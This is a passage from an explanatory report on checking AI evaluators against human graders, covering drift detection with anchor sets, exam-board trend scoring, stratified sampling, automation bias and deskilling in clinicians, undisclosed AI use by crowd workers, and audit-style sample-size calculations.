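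In the other test, the model stayed the same but was given a new prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. Scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five criteria. With a guard window of 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other 10. With a window of 50, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 runs.

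Li repeated both tests on human-rated summaries without adjusting any settings. The rule detected the version change in 50 of 60 runs. It correctly attributed the effect of the stricter prompt in all 120 runs, because that prompt lowered scores more on summaries and the drop showed up sooner in the anchors.

The number of anchors strongly affects how well the method works. With 50 anchors, and one re-scoring every 20 items, it detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs. In a further test with the same sparse set and an artificially harsher judge, the product alarm went off long before the anchor alarm, and the rule flagged a healthy product as faulty in 48 of 60 runs.

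#### What the anchors miss

All 60 detections are of the same version change, so they show that the test reliably detects that change but provide little evidence of what share of future version changes it would detect.

The test also tracks only the average gap, so it would miss a new judge that scored half the anchors higher and half lower by the same amount. Zhang and Yang warned about this kind of change in order, and it is a realistic worry. After Li's version change, the old and new judges gave the same score to only 63 to 83 percent of the chatbot answers, depending on the criterion, although the averages had barely moved. A company can check for such changes by re-scoring the whole anchor set from time to time and counting how many individual verdicts have flipped. Because the test pools all topics, it would also be slow to detect a judge that had changed only on, say, answers containing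 computer code.

When the judge and the product both change, the rule identifies only the change in the judge. Both changed in half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, and "judge" counted as the correct verdict in all of those runs, even though the company would still need to find out that its product had gotten worse.

Neither alarm uses new human verdicts, which is the most important limit for a gate. The product alarm relies on the judge's scores of current work being correct. If developers had optimised the product against the judge, those scores would rise and no alarm would sound. If what counts as a good answer had changed, the judge would still match its old baseline. Li therefore recommends having people re-label the anchors periodically, but people need to grade current work too.

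### A weekly sample of current work

Netflix uses an AI judge to vet its recommendation explanations, which are short machine-written messages about why a viewer might like a title. When the judge rejects a message, the system revises it up to three times before dropping it. To check the judge, people re-grade about 300 messages each week, and *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (August 2026) describes how the team chooses them.

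The team samples messages that went out unrevised, messages that went out after revision, and messages that the system dropped. It must include the dropped messages because it couldn't tell from published ones alone that the judge had been rejecting good messages. The team also takes more messages about newly added titles, where it expects drift to appear first. At least three people rate each message, and the majority verdict becomes the reference.

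The pass mark comes from the raters themselves. The team scores the judge and each rater against the majority verdict, on measures that include sensitivity and specificity. On each measure it requires

$$\text{judge's score} \;\ge\; \text{raters' mean} - 2 \times \text{raters' standard deviation}$$

When a week's sample has many borderline messages, the raters disagree more and the band widens, so the judge does not fail merely because the sample was hard. The team applies the rule to the whole sample and separately to the new titles.

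The rule also means that one careless grader can make the check much easier to pass. Suppose three raters have specificities of 95, 90 and 80 percent. Their mean is 88 and their standard deviation nearly 8, so the judge passes with anything above 73 percent, which is lower than the worst rater's score. If the weakest rater had scored 90 instead of 80, the bar would have been 86. A smaller bias makes the check harder to pass, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority and the judge's does not. A gate that uses this rule should probably add a fixed minimum that the evaluator must reach however much the graders disagree.

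During a five-week trial with tens of millions of viewers, the judge stayed inside the band every week on every measure, including on new titles, but the human reviewers still found problems. Some messages were acceptable or not depending on how confidently they were phrased. Others compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared labels such as genre but came from very different cultural settings. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines, which changes how both people and the judge score messages.

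A record without alarms, like this one, is weaker evidence than it may seem. The five weekly samples contain about 1,500 messages, and a sample of 300 can easily miss a fall of a few percentage points. The Netflix team says it cannot tell how the process would handle the years-long shifts it was built for. Because no alarm went off, the automatic re-tuning has never run in live service. Raters who follow the same guidelines as the judge may also agree with it about a message that both should have rejected. Reviewers caught the confusing messages only because they noted problems that the criteria did not cover.

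### Old scripts in new marking

More fresh items will not help if the graders' standards have drifted. Exam boards check human markers for this with a method called trend scoring. The board keeps answers from an earlier year, mixes them with the new ones and has the current markers score them again, ideally without knowing which are old. The old answers are the same, so if their average mark changes by more than chance would explain, the marking has changed.

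The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main survey of what US pupils know, routinely gives its current scorers a pool of responses that earlier scorers have already marked. NCES, the federal statistics agency responsible for the survey, sets limits for short questions, worth two or three points, and long ones, worth four to six. Agreement between the old and new marks should be within 8 percent of the agreement between two scorers in the earlier year on short questions, and within 10 percent on long ones. Cohen's kappa should exceed 0.7 on short questions and 0.6 on long ones, and lower figures lead to an investigation. Like Netflix, the agency compares disagreement with the normal level between people, but it takes that level from a stored record that this year's scorers cannot affect.

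Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, describe a US licensing test for new educators in which written answers made up 30 percent of the score and multiple-choice questions the rest. The testing organisation ETS was reusing two versions of the test, so the researchers mixed about 500 old sets of written answers per version into the new marking.

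On one version, the new markers were stricter, and the average total for the same candidates fell by 0.84 points out of 114. On the other, they were more lenient, and the average rose by 0.72 points out of 113. The programme regards half a point as a large error. Even so, if ETS had ignored the shift, at most 3 percent of candidates would have ended up on the other side of the pass mark. But Liao and colleagues warn that a series of small shifts in the same direction could change the standard substantially.

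Effects in other programmes have been both smaller and larger. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that cumulative drift was less than one point, on scales spanning more than 400, in a test several US states shared from 2016 to 2018. The scoring company is describing its own researchers' work, though a journal published the underlying paper. Yen, Ochieng and colleagues re-scored the first year's tests from another state's programme and found that correcting for the markers' shift changed some pupils' proficiency levels in writing (*The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*). That writing test had a single essay question, so one shift in marking could have a larger effect on pupils' results.

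For the company, trend scoring could mean replacing 50 of its 300 fresh answers with answers that people graded a year ago. If graders now give those 50 noticeably different grades, the human standard has moved, and the company should find out whether it intended that change before it blames the evaluator. Fifty answers can reveal only a large shift, but the company can combine results from several checks. It may also be able to save money by using one grader per old answer instead of two. When Liao and colleagues did this, the estimated correction differed by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on average.

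A large set of old answers can still be too narrow. In 2000 the board that oversees NAEP threw out its long-term trend in pupils' writing, including results it had already published for 1994 and 1996. About 11,000 pupils took the test each time, but as Education Week (2000) reported, the trend rested on only five or six writing tasks, and pupils do better on some tasks than on others. The problem was the small number of tasks, not the marking. Similarly, 200 anchor answers to six customer questions cover only six questions.

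### Drawing and weighting the sample

If the company picks its 300 answers at random, the evaluator will have passed about 270 of them and failed about 30. To learn more about the failed answers, the company can stratify, which means dividing the month's answers into groups and sampling each group separately. For example, it could take 150 passed answers and 150 failed ones.

The company must then weight the results. The evaluator passes 90,000 answers a month, so each sampled pass represents 600 answers, while each sampled fail represents about 67. With the error rates from the earlier example, people would find about 8 bad answers among the sampled passes and 75 among the sampled fails. Without weights, the evaluator appears to catch 75 of 83 bad answers, a specificity of 90 percent. Weighting gives the true figure of 50 percent, or 5,000 of 10,000, so a company that forgot this step could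 approve an evaluator that misses half the bad answers.

An equal split isn't ideal either, because the whole estimate of 5,000 missed answers then depends on about eight cases. For measuring specificity, the best split here is roughly 240 passes and 60 fails, and even that is only slightly more precise than a random sample. Stratifying by verdict is useful mainly because it guarantees enough passes and fails to examine.

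Over-sampling matters more for rare and serious cases. If 1,000 of the month's answers concern medicine doses, a random sample of 300 would contain about three. The company could instead take 60 dose answers and 240 others. If the evaluator were wrong on 12 of the 60 and 24 of the 240, the raw error rate would be 12 percent, but the weighted rate would be 10.1 percent because dose questions make up only 1 percent of the work. The company should look at both the weighted rate and the 20 percent error rate on dose questions, which might justify barring the evaluator from that topic alone. It should also give every other answer some known chance of selection, because sampling only for known risks would miss new ones.

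NAEP's trend scoring makes a similar compromise. It selects some old answers in proportion to how often each mark was given and others in equal numbers from each mark, partly to have enough examples of rare marks to diagnose errors. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that this kind of selection can make raters appear to have drifted when they haven't.

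Suppose 90 percent of answers are good, and last year's graders and this year's are each right 95 percent of the time. The company re-grades 150 answers that last year's graders passed and 150 that they failed. About a third of the failed answers were good ones that had been misjudged, and most of those now pass. In total, this year's graders pass about 51 of the 150 answers that had failed, and fail only about 8 of the 150 that had passed. The pass rate for these 300 answers rises from 50 to 64 percent, so the graders appear to have become much more lenient, although their standards haven't changed.

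Donoghue and Sgammato solve this by analysing the answers separately for each original mark. For answers that last year's first grader failed, the company would compare how many a second grader passed last year with how many the graders pass now. In their simulations, this kept false alarms to about 2 percent however they had selected the answers. The method works only if the company had some answers graded twice at the time, so it needs to plan for this in the first year. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) found that weighting alone corrects the estimate on average but does not make the usual significance tests reliable. The same problem arises when an automated scoring engine did the original marking.

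### Keeping items secret and retiring them

Anchors are useful only while nobody can prepare for them. Liao and colleagues note that candidates tend to remember simple essay questions, so repeating one can give later candidates advance knowledge and distort the comparison between years. Items can leak in more ways with an AI evaluator. An engineer may use the anchors as examples while improving the evaluator's prompt, or a model provider may train on data customers send. The evaluator could then reproduce the stored verdicts while getting worse at grading everything else.

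The simplest protection is never to use an item for both tuning and testing. Li never uses the anchors to calibrate the product monitor. Netflix adds each week's human-rated messages to the material it uses to tune its judge. This is reasonable because it draws a new sample the following week, but the old messages can no longer serve as an independent test. The company should also keep its anchors away from the people who build the graded system, send them to the evaluator in the same format as ordinary work, and check that its contract forbids the provider from training on them.

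If agreement rises on the anchors but not on fresh answers, the anchors may have leaked. The company should then retire the affected anchors, or the whole set if it cannot tell which ones leaked. Even without a leak, it makes sense to replace some anchors regularly, since their verdicts also go out of date. Each fresh sample can supply replacements without extra grading, because people have already graded it. Before removing the old anchors, the company should score both old and new ones with the same version of the evaluator to get a baseline for the new set. Li leaves open how often to replace anchors.

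## Keeping the human check independent and competent

A well-chosen sample of 300 answers is of little use if the people grading it rely on the AI evaluator's verdicts. Agreement between a person and the evaluator is informative because each could have erred independently. If the person has seen the evaluator's verdict, learned the rubric from examples it graded, or asked a chatbot for help, the two verdicts are no longer independent and tend to contain the same mistakes.

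### How a visible verdict inflates agreement

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 paid annotators. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, using 20 themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

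A majority of annotators chose 40 percent of GPT-4's suggested labels when working unaided, and 81 to 87 percent when the suggestions were on screen. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and superfluous labels, the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators' labels and 0.79 against those of annotators who had read the suggestions first.

Little in the annotators' behaviour would have revealed that GPT-4's labels had influenced them. They worked no faster than the unaided group, failed the comprehension checks about as often, and mostly felt more confident. They also agreed with one another more. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8 percent to as much as 38 percent, so high agreement between graders, normally a sign of quality, can also be a sign that a model has influenced them.

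On balance, the majority accepted at least two-thirds of the suggestions that unaided annotators had left out. Suppose the graders at the company with 100,000 answers a month gave way as often, on 20 of the 30 answers where they would have disagreed with the evaluator, ten in each direction:

| | Graders work blind | Graders see the verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 97% |
| Specificity | 50% | 83% |
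| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The evaluator still passes half the bad answers. Schroeder and colleagues used non-experts and a task on which unaided people often disagreed, so the effect would probably be smaller with expert graders and clear criteria.

A grader who asks another company's chatbot for help may still make the human baseline less independent of the evaluator. Llama, a model from a different developer, agreed more with GPT-4 (0.62) than with the unaided annotators (0.44).

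### Whether experts resist wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting findings, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

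| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40 and that these readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it is not a reliable measure of how often this happens at work.

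Experience offered more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI flagged an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without it.

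An AI can also mislead by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases chosen to include many AI errors. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. A "pass" from an AI evaluator could similarly lead the grader to assume there is nothing to find.

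Teaching people about AI's weaknesses does not reliably stop them from following its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

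The bias also applies to advice from humans. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. The company should therefore also hide each grader's verdict from the other graders.

### A procedure for blind grading

The company can protect its baseline with five measures, provided that its graders can judge the work unaided:

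1. It removes the evaluator's verdict, score and explanation from everything the graders see. It also shuffles the answers, because a batch made up entirely of answers the evaluator failed would reveal the verdict just as clearly.
2. It admits graders only after they pass a test on answers whose correct verdicts experts have settled without AI. Training examples come from the same experts.
3. At least two graders judge each answer separately.
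4. Where they differ, a senior grader decides, also without seeing the evaluator's verdict.
5. It records who graded each answer, which AI tools they used while grading, and how much they use the evaluator in their ordinary work.

*Who Annotates in NLP?*, a 2026 audit of how language-technology papers describe their annotators, gives a 95 percent acceptance rate in previous jobs as a typical way to screen crowd workers, and records training separately. A high acceptance rate shows that earlier clients were satisfied, but the worker may still be unable to recognise a wrong medicine dose.

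*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used a more demanding procedure to grade student essays. Graders did not know which experimental group an essay came from. Each passed a comprehension check and studied two example essays with suggested scores and reasons. Three or four people graded every essay. However, graders had a better chance of a bonus if their scores were similar to other graders' scores. This encourages consistency, but it also rewards guessing the typical score or consulting the same chatbot as everyone else. The company could instead mix in answers with known verdicts and base bonuses on how well graders' judgments match them.

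#### Why one grader is not enough

Suppose the evaluator is perfect, 30 of the 300 answers are bad, and a human grader errs on 10 percent of answers. The grader catches 27 of the bad answers but also marks 27 good ones as bad. Half of the 54 answers marked bad are actually good, so the evaluator appears to have a specificity of only 50 percent.

If two such graders work separately and an equally accurate third settles their disagreements, the first two are both wrong about the same 1 percent of answers and disagree on 18 percent. The third is wrong on a tenth of those disagreements, so the final error rate is 2.8 percent. The perfect evaluator's measured specificity rises to 79 percent. Grading this way takes 654 verdicts instead of 300 and costs $13,080 instead of $6,000.

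The calculation assumes that the graders make mistakes independently. If the first two copy the same chatbot, they never disagree, so the third has nothing to settle and all of the chatbot's errors remain.

#### Settling disagreements without favouring the evaluator

Comparing human verdicts with the AI's afterwards can still be useful. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels speakers' attributes in several languages, annotators see the model's output only after making their own first judgement, and an expert then reviews disagreements. The model found some labels that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who remarked that a dish did not look vegetarian.

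When agreement with people determines whether an evaluator may be used, reviewing only the answers on which they disagree biases the result upward. Each correction in the evaluator's favour raises agreement, while answers that both got wrong are never reviewed. Suppose people and the evaluator agree on 270 of 300 answers, or 90 percent. If the company's expert sides with the evaluator on 10 of the 30 disputed answers, agreement rises to 93 percent. But if a review of the other 270 would have found ten shared mistakes, the correct figure is still 90 percent.

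The company should therefore calculate agreement from the blind verdicts, using the senior grader only where the human graders disagreed with one another. It can reveal the evaluator's verdicts later to improve the rubric. It should also store each grader's original confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

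### Graders who use AI without saying so

In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model when asked to summarise a text (Xu and Malkin, 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*).

In their own test in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy. They flagged participants who copied questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted text into every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 84 percent of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8 percent on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. They flagged none on Prolific when the instructions asked people not to use AI. Everyone on both platforms had an approval rating above 98 percent, so the ratings did not separate the two groups.

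When asked whether they had used AI, every participant on Prolific denied it, including those the researchers had flagged. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, but estimated that at least 27.5 percent of participants still used AI, and 29 percent gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question.

Many researchers look for unusually fast work as a sign of AI use, but that may be a poor signal too. The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, most often to evaluate AI output. Forty-four had noticed AI-written responses, and 28 of those 44 cited fast completion as a sign. Six had kept such responses in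 their data without special treatment.

These studies concern written answers, and neither could tell for certain who had used AI. Nobody seems to have measured how often people who only give verdicts use AI, and their use would be harder to detect. A grader can photograph an answer, ask a chatbot on a phone and click "fail", which leaves no pasted text. For a required baseline, it is probably safer to use graders the company knows, on devices it manages, and to pay them in full even if they admit to using AI. Comprehension questions also help, since 67 percent of the suspected AI users answered one correctly, compared with 91 percent of the others.

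Even crowd workers who avoid AI may be poorly suited to provide the human baseline. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 of them to repeat text-coding tasks from published research, with copying and pasting disabled. They agreed with the original human coders less than language models did. A company that tested its evaluator against such a crowd might be checking it against people less reliable than the evaluator.

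### Graders who lose the skill

Honest, well-qualified graders could still become worse at grading if they rely on AI in their daily work. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* that each one-percentage-point rise in this rate is associated with a 3 percent lower risk of cancer after the examination.

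#### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

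The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4 percent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the true fall could be small or more than a third of the original rate.

The study's main weakness is that all four centres adopted the AI, so there was no comparison group without it. Much else also changed. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would be the same label shift that affects AI evaluators. Busier doctors may also have inspected the bowel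 more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection time.

After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. The study is therefore a reason to look for loss of skill, but it does not establish that AI caused any.

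#### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics, covering 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure needs no laboratory result but depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

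| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which is roughly between a fall of five percentage points and a rise of two. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The evidence on inexperienced doctors is weaker, because some did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase and what they learned over the two years could hide any loss of skill.

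The Norwegian trial neither confirms nor refutes the Polish result, because the two measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues tested it after the AI had been removed, and suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after clinics introduced AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called that study reassuring, but doctors' ordinary improvement over three years could mask a loss of skill.

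A company's graders are more like the Polish doctors, since they usually keep working with the evaluator between checks. It is uncertain how far either result applies to graders, because finding a polyp on a moving image is quite different from judging a written answer.

#### When a newer baseline is worse

If graders come to depend on AI, a recent baseline can be less trustworthy than an older one. Suppose that in January the company's graders recognise all 30 bad answers in the sample. The evaluator passes 15 of them, so its specificity is 50 percent. By December the graders have spent a year seeing the evaluator pass answers of this kind, and they now overlook 10 of those 15. They mark only 20 answers as bad. The evaluator fails 15 of the 20, so its measured specificity rises to 75 percent even though it has not improved. A rule based only on dates would still replace the January result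 with this less accurate one.

Graders who merely become careless have the opposite effect. Their random errors lower agreement and could keep a good evaluator from being used, as in the example of the perfect evaluator and the single grader.

Trend scoring can help the company notice either problem if it uses answers that people graded before the evaluator was in use. The company should save a set of these answers before it switches the evaluator on, because it cannot create one later.

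### Remedies and their costs

Setting aside time for practice without AI is the easiest remedy to organise. The blind check already provides some, since at the pace Singh and colleagues reported, 600 verdicts take ten graders 24 to 36 hours each. But practice alone may not be enough. The Polish doctors did 47 percent of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, so if their decline was real, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Practice would probably work better if graders learned afterwards which answers they had misjudged, though neither colonoscopy study tested this.

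Graders who never use the evaluator offer better protection. But a panel that grades only 300 answers a quarter gets little practice and may lose touch with the product. Competent people who do not use AI elsewhere will also become harder to find, and the Prolific participants' denials suggest that a company cannot simply take graders' word that they don't use it.

As a compromise, the company could have such a panel re-grade 50 of the 300 answers, for 1,000 dollars a check. If the regular graders agree with the evaluator much more often than the panel does on the same answers, they may have started to grade the way it does. As with trend scoring, the company would need to combine several checks to detect a small gap.

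Reference outcomes avoid the problem of dependent graders because they come from later events. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand's *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), two years of follow-up determined which women counted as healthy. A company with a customer-service chatbot might check whether a promised refund arrived or whether the customer came back with the same problem.

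Outcomes have costs of their own:

- Delay: after two years, the company may have replaced its evaluator several times.
- Gaps: a biopsy can show whether a growth that the doctor removed was an adenoma, but it says nothing about growths the doctor missed. Zhang and colleagues put the share of polyps that colonoscopy misses at 15 to 25 percent.
- Rarity: a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds. Sánchez reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Even with about 106,000 women, the result was compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase.

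For many qualities that evaluators grade, such as the clarity of an essay, no later outcome can show whether the grade was right, so the company has to rely on human judgement.

### When competent graders disagree

Independent experts sometimes reach different verdicts because the work is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, people agreed less both with each other and with language models on the less reliable tasks. A drop in the evaluator's agreement with people may therefore mean only that this quarter's answers were harder to judge, which is why Netflix ties its pass mark to how much its raters disagree.

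If the graders hardly agree with one another, the baseline cannot support a conclusion about the evaluator. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared AI marks for essays with human marks. With only a marking scheme, the AI's marks averaged 53.6, against 66.3 for the human markers. After the AI saw five essays with human marks, its average rose to 64.0, and its marks no longer varied more than the human ones. The AI then looked well calibrated, but the human markers agreed so little about which essays were better that it could have matched them by learning what a typical mark looks like, without learning to recognise a good essay.

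The voting rule can also change the result. When Schroeder and colleagues counted a label as correct if three of five unaided annotators chose it, the human labels covered 40 percent of GPT-4's suggestions. With the same annotators and model, requiring four annotators to choose the label reduced this to 24 percent, and requiring all five reduced it to 8 percent.

Going by the majority is reasonable when graders make independent slips, but not when a minority knows something the others do not. If two graders pass an answer about medicine and a third points out that the dose is ten times too high, the company should check the dose rather than accept the majority verdict. The senior grader therefore needs to see each grader's reasons as well as the verdicts.

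A majority can also outvote the people best placed to judge. Suppose a panel must judge whether a message insults a group that makes up a tenth of the population. If three people are chosen at random, the panel will include at least one member of that group 27 percent of the time, and members will form a majority less than 3 percent of the time. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein examined this kind of disagreement in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023). The company could recruit members of the group to judge such messages, or review a message more closely if any of them objects.

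Some disagreements have no correct resolution. Two experienced teachers may value originality and structure differently, and both may be applying the rubric properly. If the rubric is meant to allow both views, the company should keep both verdicts and not penalise the evaluator for matching either. If it isn't, the company needs to rewrite the rubric and have people regrade those answers before it uses them to judge the evaluator.

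## Setting the sample size and the pass mark

Even competent, independent graders see only a sample of answers. By chance, that sample may be easy enough for a poor evaluator to pass or hard enough for a good one to fail. The sample size and the pass mark determine how often each mistake happens.

Auditors have the same problem when they check whether a business follows its own controls, such as requiring a manager's signature on every large payment. They sample payments, count the missing signatures and decide whether to rely on the control. This is called attribute sampling because each item either has the attribute or lacks it. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US-listed companies, distinguishes between overrating a control, which may lead the auditor to miss a misstatement in the accounts, and underrating it, which leads to unnecessary work.

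The standard also tells auditors to set a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which they would still rely on the control. It suggests 5 percent or less when the sample is the main evidence, and 10 percent or more when other tests support the same conclusion.

### How many items it takes

Count each disagreement between the evaluator and the settled human verdict as an error. Suppose the company that grades 100,000 answers a month wants 95 percent confidence that its evaluator's error rate is below 5 percent. An evaluator that errs on exactly 5 percent of answers gets *n* random answers in a row right with probability 0.95<sup>n</sup>. The company needs a sample large enough that such a lucky run happens at most 5 percent of the time:

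$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

So it takes 59 answers with no errors. A worse evaluator has an even smaller chance of a clean run.

If the company wants to allow one error, it must add the probability of getting exactly one:

$$0.95^n + n \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{\,n-1} \le 0.05$$

To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent, a sample needs at least 59 answers if no errors are allowed, 93 if one is allowed and 124 if two are allowed. Derks (2024) got the same three figures when checking the tables of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) against direct calculation. At 90 percent confidence, the minimum samples fall to 45, 77 and 105. The size of the workload hardly matters, so a company with a million answers a month would need the same samples.

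The company's own evaluator disagreed with people on 30 of 300 answers. That result supports only the claim that its error rate is below about 13 percent.

### Good evaluators that fail

Suppose another evaluator has a true error rate of 2 percent, well inside the limit. Its chance of passing the 93-item test is

$$0.98^{93} + 93 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{92} \approx 0.15 + 0.29 = 0.44$$

It fails more often than it passes. The table gives the chance of passing for other error rates and for a 300-item test, which can allow eight errors.

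| True error rate | 59 items, no errors | 93 items, at most 1 error | 300 items, at most 8 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 76% | over 99% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 85% |
| 3% | 17% | 23% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 3% |

A test's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the true error rate. A perfect test would pass every evaluator with an error rate below 5 percent and fail every one above it. In real tests, the chance of passing falls gradually as the error rate rises, and the decline is more gradual with small samples. All three tests are about equally likely to fail an evaluator at the 5 percent limit, but a larger sample makes a test much less likely to fail a good one.

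The evaluator with a 2 percent error rate has only a 4 percent chance of passing four quarterly checks in a row with the 93-item test, compared with 52 percent with the 300-item test. The larger sample costs 4,140 dollars more per check, but one day of human grading while the gate is shut would cost about 66,000 dollars. An auditor who doubts a control does more work and usually reaches the right conclusion, so the PCAOB can treat unnecessary rejection mainly as a matter of efficiency. A gate also keeps the evaluator out of use while the extra work is done.

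To give this evaluator a 95 percent chance of passing each check, the company would need roughly 400 answers. Evaluators closer to the limit need far more. The AICPA table gives a sample size of 361 items when the auditor expects an error rate of 3 percent and 1,348 when the expected rate is 4 percent, and even a sample that large can fail by chance. Looking for an evaluator that is comfortably better than the limit is therefore more practical than trying to certify one that barely meets it.

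Letting a failed evaluator try again on new answers also makes it easier for bad evaluators to pass. An evaluator with a 5 percent error rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing each time, but a 14 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

A larger sample also does not reduce the risk that the graders fail to recognise an error. Auditors call this nonsampling risk, and it would remain even if people re-graded every answer.

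### Rare failures

If the company mainly worries about bad answers getting through, the number of bad answers in the sample matters most. To show that the evaluator catches more than 95 percent of them, people must find 59 bad answers, and the evaluator must have marked every one as a fail. When 10 percent of answers are bad, people must grade about 590 answers to find that many, which costs 11,800 dollars.

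For rare and dangerous failures, the numbers quickly become impractical. The US agency that inspects meat and poultry uses the same arithmetic to decide how many samples to test. According to FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), if a share *v* of items violates a rule, the probability of finding at least one violation in *n* random samples is

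$$1 - (1 - v)^n$$

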